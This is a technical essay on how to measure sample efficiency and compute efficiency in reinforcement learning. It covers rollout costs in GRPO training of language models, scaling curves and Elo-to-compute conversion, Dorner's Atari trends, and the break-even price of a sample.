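If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The correct answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. There is no tree search, so the compute needed for a sample depends on the size of the model and the length of the answer.

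### What an answer costs

Generating a token takes one evaluation of the model and training on it takes the usual three. If the system uses each answer once, generation should therefore account for about a quarter of the arithmetic, but it usually takes well over half of the time.

The share of training time spent generating answers rises with their length. In the *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) training run, generation took 37% of the time for the smaller model and 23% for the larger one during the first stage, which used short answers. In the second stage, which used long answers, it took 81% and 87%. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 91% for a maths model and 84% for a coding model with a limit of 16,000 tokens per answer, and more than 95% with limits of 32,000 or above. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues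 measured 49% on ordinary production-style answers and 58% on longer ones. For agents that take many actions per run, *Selective Rollout* (2026) puts the share at about 95%.

Generation takes longer than its amount of arithmetic would suggest because each token in an answer depends on the ones before it, so the GPU has to read the network's weights from memory for every new token. Training can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once. Unusually long answers also add delay. In one step measured in *EfficientRollout* (2026), half of the answers were finished within 10 seconds and 99% within 30, but the last one took 123. If training has to wait for the last answer, most of the GPUs are idle for much of that time. These shares are therefore shares of GPU-hours rather than arithmetic.

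### Fewer answers or faster ones

Gholipour and colleagues compared 80 methods for making generation more efficient. For 50 of them, the only reported gain is producing the same answers faster. For 17, it is needing fewer answers or learning more from them, and for 12, both kinds of gain are reported. So for most of these methods, nobody has shown whether both samples and compute fell. The table lists some of the clearest results, with most figures taken from Gholipour and colleagues' survey. The figures can't be ranked against each other because the models, hardware and baselines differ.

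| Method | Answers generated | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous generation (AReaL) | No reduction reported | 2.77 times the throughput |
| Drafting several tokens at once | Unchanged | Each step 1.41 times faster |
| Skipping problems (GRESO) | Up to 3.35 times fewer | Training 2.0 times faster |
| Skipping problems (MoPPS) | 75% to 79% fewer | Training 1.8 times faster |
| Replaying old answers (POPO) | About 70% fewer | Not reported |

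Asynchronous systems keep generating answers while the model trains. This removes idle time, but some answers come from an older version of the model. If the current model learns less from those answers, it may need more of them, which throughput figures don't measure.

In *speculative decoding*, a fast predictor drafts several tokens, and the full model then checks them in one pass. In the tests in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026), this cut generation time from 100 seconds per training step to 56.6. The rest of the step took as long as before, so the whole step became only 1.41 times faster. Accuracy rose at the same rate per step as before, so training sped up but sample efficiency did not change.

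Skipping problems works because many groups of answers teach GRPO nothing. If every answer in a group is right, or every answer is wrong, all the advantages are zero. For a model that solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of G answers is wasted in this way is

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

With groups of eight, this is under 1% when p is 0.5, 43% when p is 0.9 and 66% when p is 0.95. At 0.95, the model has to generate roughly three groups for each useful one. More groups are wasted as training succeeds, because more of the problems become easy.

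A widely used remedy, from a method called DAPO, is to generate extra groups of answers and discard the useless ones. This improves the training batches, but *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that generating the discarded answers still takes compute. Its method, like GRESO and MoPPS, predicts which problems are worth attempting before the model writes anything. *Selective Rollout* stops a group partway when its runs seem likely to end with the same reward.

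GRESO cut the number of answers by up to 3.35 times and total training time by half, while accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of the baseline. Training time should fall by less than the number of answers, since skipping answers doesn't shorten the rest of a training step. But samples and compute still fell together, as they did in Go. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) found that generation time is roughly proportional to the number of answers once batches are large enough, so a method that needs fewer answers should normally save time too.

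Replay is less common with language models than in Atari. Under GRPO, each answer normally contributes to one update and is then discarded, whereas EfficientZero used each step about 300 times. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, explain that a language model changes quickly with each update, so stored answers soon become unrepresentative of its current output and can destabilise training. Their method replays stored answers with large advantages, always mixed with fresh ones, and discards stored answers after a fixed number of steps. Gholipour and colleagues list a gain of 4.35 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter model, using the same number of fresh answers.

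How much compute replay saves depends on whether it is measured in arithmetic or GPU-hours. Generating a new answer and training on it takes the equivalent of four forward passes per token, while training on an old answer takes three, so replacing a new answer with an old one saves only about a quarter of the arithmetic. It could save more than half of the GPU-hours, because it skips generation, which is the slow part. Producing the old answers also takes compute. *RLEP* (2025) replays correct answers collected with a model from an earlier training run, so a full account of its compute would include that run.

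### Learning faster and reaching a higher ceiling

Most of these comparisons come from short runs, and a method that leads early may not lead later. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how performance changes as training continues. Most of its runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 maths problems. Each update used 16 answers to each of 48 problems. Of the 80 GPUs in a typical run, 64 only generated answers.

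Every 100 updates, Khatri and colleagues tested the model on 1,000 problems kept out of training. They fitted the share of correct answers, R, with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

C is the compute used so far, in GPU-hours, and R₀ is the starting score. A is the *ceiling*, the score that the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total improvement, and B sets how steeply the score rises around that point. Together, C_mid and B describe how quickly the model approaches the ceiling.

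They first tested changes one at a time in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. Asynchronous generation mainly increased speed. Their preferred version sends new weights to the generating GPUs after every update, even in the middle of an answer, and reached a similar ceiling sooner than a version that generates in large blocks. The software that generates answers and the software that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using more precise arithmetic in the last layer reduces this mismatch, and it raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Leaving out groups with identical rewards also raised the ceiling, as did permanently dropping problems that the model solved at least 90% of the time.

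Khatri and colleagues then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and reversed them one by one, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. All the ceilings fell within 0.02 of each other, about the variation between identical runs, and the runs differed mostly in speed. A change can therefore raise the ceiling of a weak recipe but only speed up a strong one, perhaps because several changes fix the same instability.

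The curves also predicted later performance well. Khatri and colleagues ran ScaleRL for 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half of the run, with a ceiling of 0.645, closely matched the second half.

Only a gain in speed can be expressed as a single efficiency factor. If a change makes each GPU-hour as effective as k were before, the new curve is R(kC). This divides C_mid by k and leaves A and B unchanged, so every score takes 1/k as much compute. If B changes, the factor depends on the target score. With the same A and C_mid, a run with a B of 1.77 needs 1.16 times as much compute as one with a B of 2.01 to get 90% of the improvement, and 1.36 times as much to get 99%. If the ceiling A rises, the old method can't reach some scores with any amount of compute, so no finite factor describes the gain at those scores.

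Khatri and colleagues fitted a ceiling of 0.610 when answers were limited to about 14,000 tokens and 0.645 when the limit was about 32,000, but the longer limit also raised C_mid from 2,542 to 11,272 GPU-hours. The table below gives the compute needed to reach several scores, calculated from their fitted values. It assumes a starting score of 0.3, though starting from 0.2 gives nearly the same ratios.

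| Target score | GPU-hours, 14,000 tokens | GPU-hours, 32,000 tokens | Efficiency factor of the longer limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2,500 | 9,800 | 0.25 |
| 0.55 | 5,300 | 18,800 | 0.28 |
| 0.60 | 14,900 | 30,800 | 0.49 |
| 0.62 | Out of reach | 43,400 | None |

A researcher who stopped at 0.55 would conclude that the longer limit wastes almost three quarters of the compute. Larger batches show the same pattern, with slower progress at first and a higher ceiling. Some developers try to get both the faster start and the higher ceiling by raising the token limit during training. Gholipour and colleagues cite DeepScaleR, which raised its limit from 8,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 24,000, and used about 3,800 GPU-hours. Its developers estimated that training with the full limit from the start would have taken 70,000 GPU-hours, but that figure doesn't come from an actual run.

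### Programs written by a pretrained model

Khatri and colleagues also trained a much larger model, which outperformed the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Part of that saving comes from pretraining, since the larger model started with more knowledge and capacity. Other systems use a pretrained model to avoid most interaction with an environment.

A language model can write the environment's rules as a program. WorldCoder, a 2024 system, writes such a program from its own experience and then plans with it. A rule such as "a locked door opens only for an agent carrying the key" takes a line or two of code and applies to every locked door. A Dreamer-type world model starts from random weights and has to learn the same rule from many examples.

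If the environment's source code is available, the model can read the rules directly. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Cui et al., 2026) gave the code of 16 tasks to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-6 Astra. Codex wrote a program to choose the actions, tested it, studied the failures and revised it. The finished program runs without the language model and receives the same observations as the competing agents. The paper counted every environment step used in development, including those in failed attempts, until a program passed a test of 100 episodes.

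| Task | Best reinforcement learning agent | Its steps | Codex's steps | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FourRooms, finding a goal in a grid | DreamerV3 | 3,100,000 | 3,651 | 849 |
| DoorKey, fetching a key to open a door | DreamerV3 | 400,000 | 1,789 | 224 |
| Spread, three agents covering three targets | SeqWM | 166,667 | 2,500 | 67 |
| LunarLander without wind | DreamerV3 | 1,100,000 | 20,316 | 54 |
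| BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot | PPO | 633,333 | 529,773 | 1.2 |

In some tasks, Codex wrote a working program before any interaction. In Spread, for example, an episode lasts 25 steps, so the 2,500 steps were exactly the 100 episodes of the first test, which only confirmed that the program worked.

The advantage nearly disappeared in BipedalWalker, where success depends more on exact forces and timing than on knowing the rules. DreamerV3 also reached a higher final score there. In tests using only recorded data, Codex's programs averaged 59.9 on simulated running and hopping, compared with 80.6 for the best learning method.

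Zhang and colleagues also ran Codex without the source code, giving it only task descriptions and the results of its attempts. It still solved all four grid tasks every time. In the StarCraft battles its average win rate fell from 96% to 92%, while the standard reinforcement learning agent won 43%. So most of the improvement in final scores came from what the pretrained model already knew and could work out. These tasks are public benchmarks, so the model may well have seen their code or solutions during pretraining. Reading the code helped much more in a kitchen task with few complete demonstrations, where it raised the score from 41 to 96. This comparison covers only scores, so it doesn't show how much of the 849-fold or 224-fold reduction in steps would remain without the code.

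### Where the pretraining compute belongs

An 849-fold reduction in environment steps improves sample efficiency, but its effect on compute depends on how much of the pretraining is counted. Pretraining usually uses the most compute. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model released in 2025, used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. According to Khatri and colleagues, that was 3.75% of its pretraining compute, which implies about 2.7 million GPU-hours of pretraining.

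The argument for counting all of the pretraining is that it made the saving possible. DreamerV3 began with random weights, while Codex began with a model trained on a vast amount of text and code. If pretraining were left out, a developer could improve any efficiency figure by moving work into it from the counted stage. Developers do shift compute between the stages. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on scaling up the later stages of training on a smaller model. Counting only reinforcement learning would show the increase in that stage but not the fall in the total.

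Pretraining substitutes for interaction, but for hard reasoning problems it is also necessary, because no feasible amount of sampling could replace it. A model with random weights would almost never write a correct answer, so nearly every group would have identical rewards and the model would learn almost nothing from GRPO.

The argument for dividing pretraining compute among projects is that one pretrained model serves many purposes. If 1,000 projects used the same model and each counted its full pretraining, their combined total would include that compute 1,000 times. Producing a program for one more task also requires no additional pretraining. *CantoneseLLM v2* follows this approach in practice, listing 1,697 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning and 327 for the project's other training, but not the pretraining of the models it started from.

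Suppose pretraining takes P GPU-hours, and the model then needs m more for each task. If training an agent from scratch takes S per task, the pretrained model uses less compute overall once the number of tasks exceeds

P / (S − m)

With P at 2.7 million, S at 20 and m at 1, that is about 140,000 tasks. A popular model may easily pass that number, but a model trained only to solve grid puzzles would not. Spreading P over tasks makes each task's share depend on how many other people use the model, so a method could appear to become more efficient every month without changing.

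The compute for the task itself, m, counts under either view. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it includes all the reasoning Codex did, at its maximum reasoning effort, while reading code, writing programs and studying failures. They acknowledge that this compute should be considered, but their efficiency comparison counts only environment steps. For a grid puzzle that a simulator can run thousands of times a second, generating Codex's tokens could easily take more compute than the steps it avoided.

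## How fast efficiency has improved: the measured rates

A figure such as KataGo's factor of 50 compares two systems. Calculating a rate of progress requires a series of dated systems measured at the same level of performance. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) provides the main such series for reinforcement learning, based on the number of samples needed in Atari games and simulated control tasks. For compute there are only isolated comparisons, including two from OpenAI for Go and the video game Dota 2.

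### Samples needed to reach a fixed score

Dorner defines an algorithm's sample efficiency on a task as 1/S, where S is the number of samples it needs to reach a chosen score. Dorner read S off the training curves in published papers, at the point where each curve first reaches the score, without rerunning any experiments. Dorner then took the lowest S reported by each paper's publication date and fitted an exponential to these records. A paper that brings no improvement adds a data point at the old record, so periods of stagnation lower the estimated rate.

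On Atari, the target is an earlier agent's median human-normalised score over 57 games. Double DQN, Dueling DQN and C51 are successors of DQN.

| Tasks | Target score | Doubling time of sample efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | DQN's | 11 months |
| Atari | Double DQN's | 10 months |
| Atari | Dueling DQN's | 15 months |
| Atari | C51's | 18 months |
| Control from measurements, five tasks | Two scores per task | 5 to 24 months, average 11 |
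| Control from images, four tasks | Three scores per task | 4 to 9 months, average 5 |

The number of samples needed falls by slightly more than half each year if sample efficiency doubles every 11 months, and by about four fifths if it doubles every 5 months.

The doubling time can depend as much on the choice of score as on the choice of task. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it is 24 months at a score of 1,000 and 8 months at 3,000. The fitting method also matters when the record rarely changes. At C51's level, where the record changed only once in three years, fitting only the dates of new records gives a doubling time of 1.2 months, while carrying the last record forward to August 2020 gives 43 months. At DQN's level, the same choices give 8 to 12 months, so the estimate there is much less sensitive to the method.

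Many published training curves also fall short of the final scores reported in the same papers. DQN's shortfall is among the largest, which may exaggerate later progress. Dorner also had to leave out MuZero Reanalyse, a very sample-efficient agent, for lack of a training curve, which may understate progress.

A larger problem is that most early developers wanted high final scores and didn't tune their agents to save samples. When researchers retuned Rainbow for small numbers of samples, its sample efficiency rose more than tenfold. Kielak's retuned version made 32 times as many updates per step as the original. With a tenth of the samples, it would make about three times as many updates in total, so a tenfold gain in sample efficiency could come with a loss in compute efficiency.

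This probably didn't happen much in the main Atari series. Dorner notes that the DQN variants that dominate the series all used networks of the same size, and that most improvements needed far less extra compute per sample than Kielak's. For these agents, using fewer samples probably reduced total compute as well.

Dorner warns against extrapolating the trends, because at the rate measured for a simple walking task, the number of samples needed to score 400 would fall to one within six and a half years.

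### More frames in less time

Developers trained on more frames over time, even though fewer were needed to reach a fixed score. DQN used 200 million frames per game in 2015, equivalent to about 39 days of play. By 2020, the most ambitious projects used 90 billion, equivalent to almost 48 years. This was a 450-fold increase, with a doubling time of around 7 months.

Training time fell over the same period. DQN trained for 9.5 days, while MuZero, in 2019, trained for 12 hours and processed 20 billion frames, 1,900 times as many per hour as DQN. The speed-up came largely from parallel hardware. MuZero used 40 TPU chips per game, and some earlier agents used hundreds of processor cores to play the games. Neither the growth in frames nor the fall in hours measures efficiency, because developers were using more frames and hardware to reach higher scores sooner.

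Dorner also found that the record median score doubled about every 12 months without a limit on frames, and every 23 months among agents that used 200 million frames. Dorner concludes that roughly half of the progress came from using more samples, and the rest from better algorithms and more compute per sample. Both doubling times are based on few data points.

### Since 2020

Nobody appears to have extended Dorner's series. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) still cites it as the measurement for reinforcement learning, and *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) uses the 11-month figure for 2015 to 2019 as a measure of software efficiency, next to a 9-month doubling time for computer vision. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the vision figure refers to compute and Dorner's to samples.

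The Atari 100k results can't fill the gap, because that benchmark fixes the number of frames instead of the score. EfficientZero in 2021 and BBF in 2023 both roughly matched DQN with one five-hundredth of the frames, and any later agent that matches DQN on this budget will get the same factor of 500. If efficiency had doubled every 11 months after DQN's publication, it would have improved by a factor of about 165 by the date of EfficientZero and about 500 by the date of BBF. The new results are thus about as large as the old trend would suggest, but they don't show whether progress has sped up or slowed down. They also use different sets of games and different averages.

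These agents' sample savings are also a weaker guide to compute savings, since EfficientZero probably used more arithmetic than DQN. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) reports that sample-efficient agents take a long time to reach a given score on the 26 games, though their developers weren't aiming for speed.

*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) compares two agents at a fixed level of performance, beating the human reference in all 57 Atari games. Agent57, released in 2020, was the first agent to reach that level and needed 78 billion frames, while the 2022 agent needed 390 million. The 200-fold reduction depends on each agent's slowest game, because the count stops only when the last game passes the human score. For individual games, the reduction ranges from 9-fold in Road Runner to 721-fold in Skiing,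 with a median of 35-fold.

The overall saving across the 30 months between the two papers implies that sample efficiency doubled about every 4 months. The doubling time was 6 months for the median game and more than 9 months for Road Runner. But these rates come from only two agents, and Kapturowski and colleagues built the second by removing bottlenecks from the first.

### OpenAI's figures for Go and Dota 2

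Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, took the same approach with compute. In their main series, which covers image classification, the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. For games, they had only pairs of systems to compare, not a series.

In Go, they estimate that AlphaZero reached the level of AlphaGo Zero with 8 times less compute about a year later. OpenAI had previously estimated that AlphaZero's whole run took 4.4 times less compute. AlphaZero drew level after 390,000 of its 700,000 updates, so the factor is

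4.4 × 700,000 / 390,000 ≈ 8

This calculation counts AlphaZero's compute only up to the point where it matched AlphaGo Zero, but counts all of AlphaGo Zero's. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, note that AlphaGo Zero improved very little late in training. A shorter run might have been almost as strong, which would reduce the factor. Hernandez and Brown found the same effect in their image series: ending AlexNet's training once it had nearly reached its final accuracy would lower the gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. The Go figure also depends on which AlphaZero run the estimate describes, because the later published run used about nine times as many chip-years as the earlier one.

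*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares two versions of OpenAI Five, which learned the game by self-play and beat the world champions, OG. The original training run lasted ten months, and its developers used techniques they called "surgery" to continue training whenever they changed the network or the game changed. They then trained a new system, Rerun, from scratch with the final design, and it reached the same skill with one-fifth of the compute.

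Hernandez and Brown date this result to two months after the match against OG, but OpenAI's summary of their study gives three months. The implied doubling time is about 25 days if the gap was two months and 39 days if it was three. At 25 days, efficiency would grow about 25,000-fold in a year, which plainly could not last. Hernandez and Brown separate the Go and Dota 2 results from their longer series because each covers a short period and mostly the work of one research group.

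Large gains are common soon after a first success because the first run includes training spent on finding a design that works. OpenAI Five spent part of its ten months training inferior networks, and had to adapt to changes in the game about every two weeks. Rerun avoided both, but developers can make these savings only once. They also have little reason to improve efficiency before they know that a system will work. KataGo's factor of 50 also needs caution as a rate of improvement, because it compares two programs from nearly the same date.

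Measuring only from the first success can also understate progress. Hernandez and Brown suggest that scaling up DQN to match AlphaGo at Go could have taken 1,000 or more times AlphaGo's compute. Nobody would have attempted such a run, so the improvement that made AlphaGo possible isn't counted in any measured efficiency gain.

### Converting Elo into compute

Many papers report how much stronger a new method is after equal training, but not how much less compute it needs to reach the same strength. Calculating the compute savings from the strength gain requires a *scaling curve*, which shows how strength grows with compute.

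*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how playing strength changes with compute in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of pieces. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-type systems of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and played 2,800 saved versions against each other. The curve of the best rating at each amount of compute is flat while play is nearly random, then rises by about 500 Elo for every tenfold increase in compute, and flattens again at perfect play.

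Neumann and Gros did the same for Connect Four and Pentago, a game about getting five pieces in a row on a board with rotating quarters. They express the result as an expected score for player i against player j:

E = 1 / (1 + (C_j / C_i)^α)

C_i and C_j are the amounts of self-play compute used to train the two players, each with a network of the best size for its compute budget. A tenfold increase in compute adds 400 × α Elo. In Connect Four and Pentago, α is 0.55, which gives 220 Elo, while Jones's results for Hex correspond to an α of roughly 1.3. A player with twice its opponent's training compute should therefore score about 59% in the first two games and about 70% in Hex. Neumann and Gros don't know why the exponents differ, but suggest that the type of game or the shape of the networks might explain it.

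To convert a rating gain at equal compute into a compute factor, the formula is

compute factor = 10^(Elo gain / Elo gained per tenfold compute)

Regret-guided restarts, the method of Tsai and colleagues, finished 84 Elo ahead of AlphaZero in 11×11 Hex after the same number of samples. At Jones's slope of 500 Elo per factor of 10, that lead corresponds to an efficiency gain of 10^(84/500), or about 1.5 times. Each round of training took 1.25 times as long, so the net gain is about 1.2 times. The slope for Connect Four would give a net gain of 1.9 times. Jones's slope is the better choice because it comes from Hex, although Jones used smaller boards and different networks.

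### How the level changes the answer

The conversion works only on the rising part of the curve. For 9×9 Hex, Jones's fitted line is

Elo = 510 × log₁₀(C) − 8,270

with a minimum of −1,860 for nearly random play and a maximum of 0 for perfect play. Suppose that a new method always needs a quarter of the old method's compute. The table shows what someone would conclude by training both with equal compute and converting the difference in Elo.

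| Compute for each method (operations) | Old method's Elo | New method's Elo | Gain | Compute factor from the conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | −1,860 | −1,843 | 17 | 1.1 |
| 10¹⁴ | −1,130 | −823 | 307 | 4.0 |
| 10¹⁶ | −110 | 0 | 110 | 1.6 |
| 10¹⁷ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The true saving is fourfold in every row, but the conversion gives that figure only in the second. It fails in the first row because both methods have barely begun to learn, and in the last two because the new method has no room left to improve. Measuring the compute each method needs to reach a fixed rating, such as −800, avoids this problem.

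Even on the rising part of the curve, the factor depends on the rating if the new method has a steeper curve, as with the curves for language models. For example, if two methods start out equal, but the old one gains 220 Elo per tenfold increase in compute and the new one gains 250, the new method needs 1.3 times less compute to reach 220 Elo above the starting point and 2.3 times less to reach 660 Elo above it.

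Win rates have a similar limit. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that a chess program's win rate against people can't exceed 100%, but its playing strength can keep rising. Once two programs win every game against the same weak opponent, their win rates no longer show which one learned with less compute.

Neumann and Gros also found that larger networks reached higher ratings from the same number of positions. But each evaluation by a larger network takes more compute, so the most sample-efficient network wasn't always the best choice for a given compute budget.

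### Games without an opponent

Ordinary game scores are harder to convert into compute than Elo ratings. In StarPilot, a shooting game, the agent gets 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level. Hilton and colleagues explain that an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20. Doubling the score from 10 to 20 may therefore take much less than twice the compute.

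*Intrinsic performance* replaces a score with the least compute that any network in a reference family needs to reach that score. If the reference family needs 10¹⁷ operations to average 15 points and a new method needs 10¹⁶, the new method's compute factor at that score is 10. Measuring intrinsic performance requires training networks of many sizes to find which one uses the least compute at each score.

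Zheng and colleagues gave single-player agents Elo ratings. They tested every agent on the same set of game levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win. The best rating rose by 241 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute in StarPilot and by 224 in Craftax, a survival game. Curves fitted to smaller runs predicted Elo well at larger budgets, but raw scores poorly.

These slopes are close to the slope of 220 for Connect Four and Pentago, but this may be a coincidence because a "win" here means only a higher score on the same level. Zheng and colleagues also found that the best network size in Craftax didn't always grow with compute, and they doubt that every environment has a simple scaling law. So converting a score gain in a new environment requires a curve measured in that environment.

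## How to count a gain when compute produces the data

Histories and forecasts of AI progress usually measure savings like these in *effective compute*, which Epoch AI defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in compute efficiency. If a new algorithm reaches the old one's score with a third of the compute, a run of 100 GPU-hours with the new algorithm has an effective compute of 300 GPU-hours, the amount the old algorithm would have needed to do as well. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls this factor of 3 the new algorithm's compute-equivalent gain.

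The compute total has to include the compute that produced the training data. Epoch AI points out that this compute is often left out in distillation, where a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. Counting only DistilBERT's own training gives a 33-fold gain, but the two models together took 103% of BERT's compute. The omission would be worse in self-play. Generating the games took more than 99% of the compute in AlphaZero's Go run.

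### Compute-augmenting and data-augmenting progress

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, divided progress in image recognition into two parts. A *compute-augmenting* improvement raises accuracy in the way that more compute would, and a *data-augmenting* one in the way that more training images would. Their model is

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α₂ × (year − 2012) + α₃ × log(compute)

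D = β₁ + β₂ × (year − 2012) + β₃ × log(images)

Here σ is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. Because the model multiplies the two parts, a shortage of either images or compute limits accuracy, however much there is of the other. The year is a proxy for better algorithms. If a year adds as much to C as doubling the compute does, a year of algorithmic progress has doubled effective compute.

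When the model was fitted to about a hundred image classifiers, the estimated growth was 101% a year for effective compute and 38% for effective data. The range for the data figure runs from −47% to 134%, so the true value could be zero. These rates are logarithmic, so 101% means growth by a factor of about 2.7 a year, not a doubling.

Erdil and Besiroglu measured how much each part contributed to accuracy by taking pairs of older and newer classifiers and replacing the older one's inputs with the newer one's, one at a time. The effect of each replacement depends on the order, so they averaged over all possible orders, which gives Shapley values. According to Epoch AI's summary of the study, more than 75% of algorithmic progress was compute-augmenting. For the individual pairs, the share ranges from 80% to 92%.

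This procedure assumes that one input can change while the others stay the same, which is possible with photographs. People had taken and labelled AlexNet's 1.28 million training images before training began, so a developer can use more compute on the same images by training a larger network or making more passes over them.

In self-play, the number of games depends on compute, so it isn't a separate input. If each game takes as much compute as before, developers can't run ten times as many games with the same compute, so averaging over all orders would require estimates for impossible runs. They can get more games from a fixed amount of compute by searching less deeply, but that changes the algorithm. The 75% figure therefore doesn't apply to self-play. An algorithm that needs fewer games would be data-augmenting by the study's definition, but it saves the compute those games would have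 taken.

The size of that saving depends on how much of the total goes into producing data. Let this share be s, and suppose that an algorithm needs k times fewer samples but the same total amount of training. Its gain in compute efficiency is

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If AlphaZero's Go run had needed a tenth as many positions for the same amount of training, its total compute would have fallen by a factor of about 9.8. When a language model trains on each of its answers once, generation takes about a quarter of the arithmetic, so the same reduction would cut total compute by a factor of only 1.3.

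### Counting one saving twice

Suppose an old self-play program needs 10 million games to reach some strength, and a new one needs 1 million. Each game takes 160,000 network evaluations in both cases, so the total falls from 1.6 trillion evaluations to 160 billion. The tenfold gain in sample efficiency and the tenfold gain in compute efficiency are the same gain, so multiplying them to get a 100-fold gain in effective compute counts it twice. A 100-fold gain would mean the old program needs 16 trillion evaluations to match the new one, when it needs 1.6 trillion.

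Counting the same gain twice produces an error that compounds each year. If the number of games needed halves every year for five years and the compute per game stays the same, effective compute grows 32-fold. Counting each halving as both data progress and compute progress would give 1,024-fold growth.

One multiplication is correct:

gain in compute efficiency = reduction in samples × reduction in compute per sample

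KataGo needed 10 to 14 times fewer samples than ELF OpenGo and about 50 times less compute, so it used about 4 times less compute per sample. The 50-fold reduction in compute already includes the effect of using fewer samples, so multiplying the two reductions to get 500 to 700 would count that effect twice.

The product of the two gains isn't meaningful even when the data comes from outside the computer. If a method halves both the robot time and the GPU time a project needs, the total cost of the two falls by half, not by three quarters.

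### Counting frames as compute

The opposite error is to treat a saving in samples as a saving in compute when compute per sample has risen. EfficientZero roughly matched DQN's score with 500 times fewer frames. A 500-fold gain in effective compute would mean that DQN needed 500 times as much compute as EfficientZero to reach that score, but it probably needed at most half as much. The figure of 500 would therefore overstate the gain by a factor of at least 1,000. In the formula above, samples fell by a factor of 500 while compute per sample probably rose at least 1,000-fold.

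BBF also matched DQN with 500 times fewer frames. DQN made 1.65 billion network evaluations and BBF made about 16 times fewer, but each BBF evaluation probably takes at least 16 times as much arithmetic because its network is wider and deeper, so BBF saved little or no computation.

Counting frames can also hide a saving in compute. BBF and EfficientZero have similar interquartile mean scores after the same 100,000 steps, so BBF shows no gain in sample efficiency, but it used between a seventh and a quarter of EfficientZero's GPU-hours.

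### The break-even price of a sample

Whether EfficientZero's way of learning is better than DQN's depends on what a sample costs. Let a frugal algorithm use N_f samples and C_f of its own compute, and let a wasteful one reach the same score with N_w samples and C_w of compute. The algorithm's own compute includes its updates and any searches. The sample price p covers what the environment adds for each step, whether that is simulator time or wages. The frugal algorithm has the lower total if

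C_f + p × N_f < C_w + p × N_w

Rearranging gives the break-even price:

p = (C_f − C_w) / (N_w − N_f) = extra training compute / samples saved

An algorithm that needs fewer samples but more compute is cheaper overall only when the price per sample is above the break-even price, at which both algorithms cost the same in total. If it also needs less compute, as KataGo does, the break-even price is negative and it is cheaper at any price per sample.

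In a hypothetical comparison, one agent needs 10 million steps and 2 GPU-hours of its own compute to reach a given score. A more sample-efficient agent reaches the same score with 100,000 steps and 13 GPU-hours. The second agent uses 11 more GPU-hours to save 9.9 million steps, so the two break even when the simulator takes 39,600 GPU-seconds divided by 9.9 million, or 4 milliseconds of GPU time, per step.

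For example, a fast simulator might run 100,000 steps a second on one GPU, and a slow one 25. A robot might take ten actions a second and cost $50 an hour, including its supervisor. If a GPU costs $2 an hour, each action costs as much as 2.5 seconds of GPU time.

| Environment (hypothetical) | Price per step, in GPU time | Wasteful agent's total, in GPU-hours | Frugal agent's total, in GPU-hours | Frugal agent's gain |
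|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast simulator | 0.01 milliseconds | 2.03 | 13.0 | 0.16 |
| Slow simulator | 40 milliseconds | 113 | 14.1 | 8 |
| Robot | 2.5 seconds | 6,946 | 82.4 | 84 |

The agents are the same in every row, but the frugal agent's gain ranges from 0.16 to 84, depending on how much compute the simulator uses per sample. If the simulator used none, the gain would be 2/13, the ratio of the agents' own compute. As simulator compute per sample rises, the gain approaches 100, the ratio of their samples. Efficiency can also change without any change to an algorithm. Making the slow simulator a thousand times faster would turn the frugal agent from the better choice into the worse one.

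In BBF's published results, making 8 updates per step instead of 2 reached DQN's score in at most about 100,000 fewer steps but took at least 2.5 more GPU-hours. That is at least 90 milliseconds of GPU time for each step saved. An Atari step takes less than a millisecond of processor time at the emulator's full speed and 67 milliseconds at the speed of the original console. The extra updates would therefore cost more than the steps they saved, even if the emulator were as slow as the console and processor time were as expensive as GPU time.

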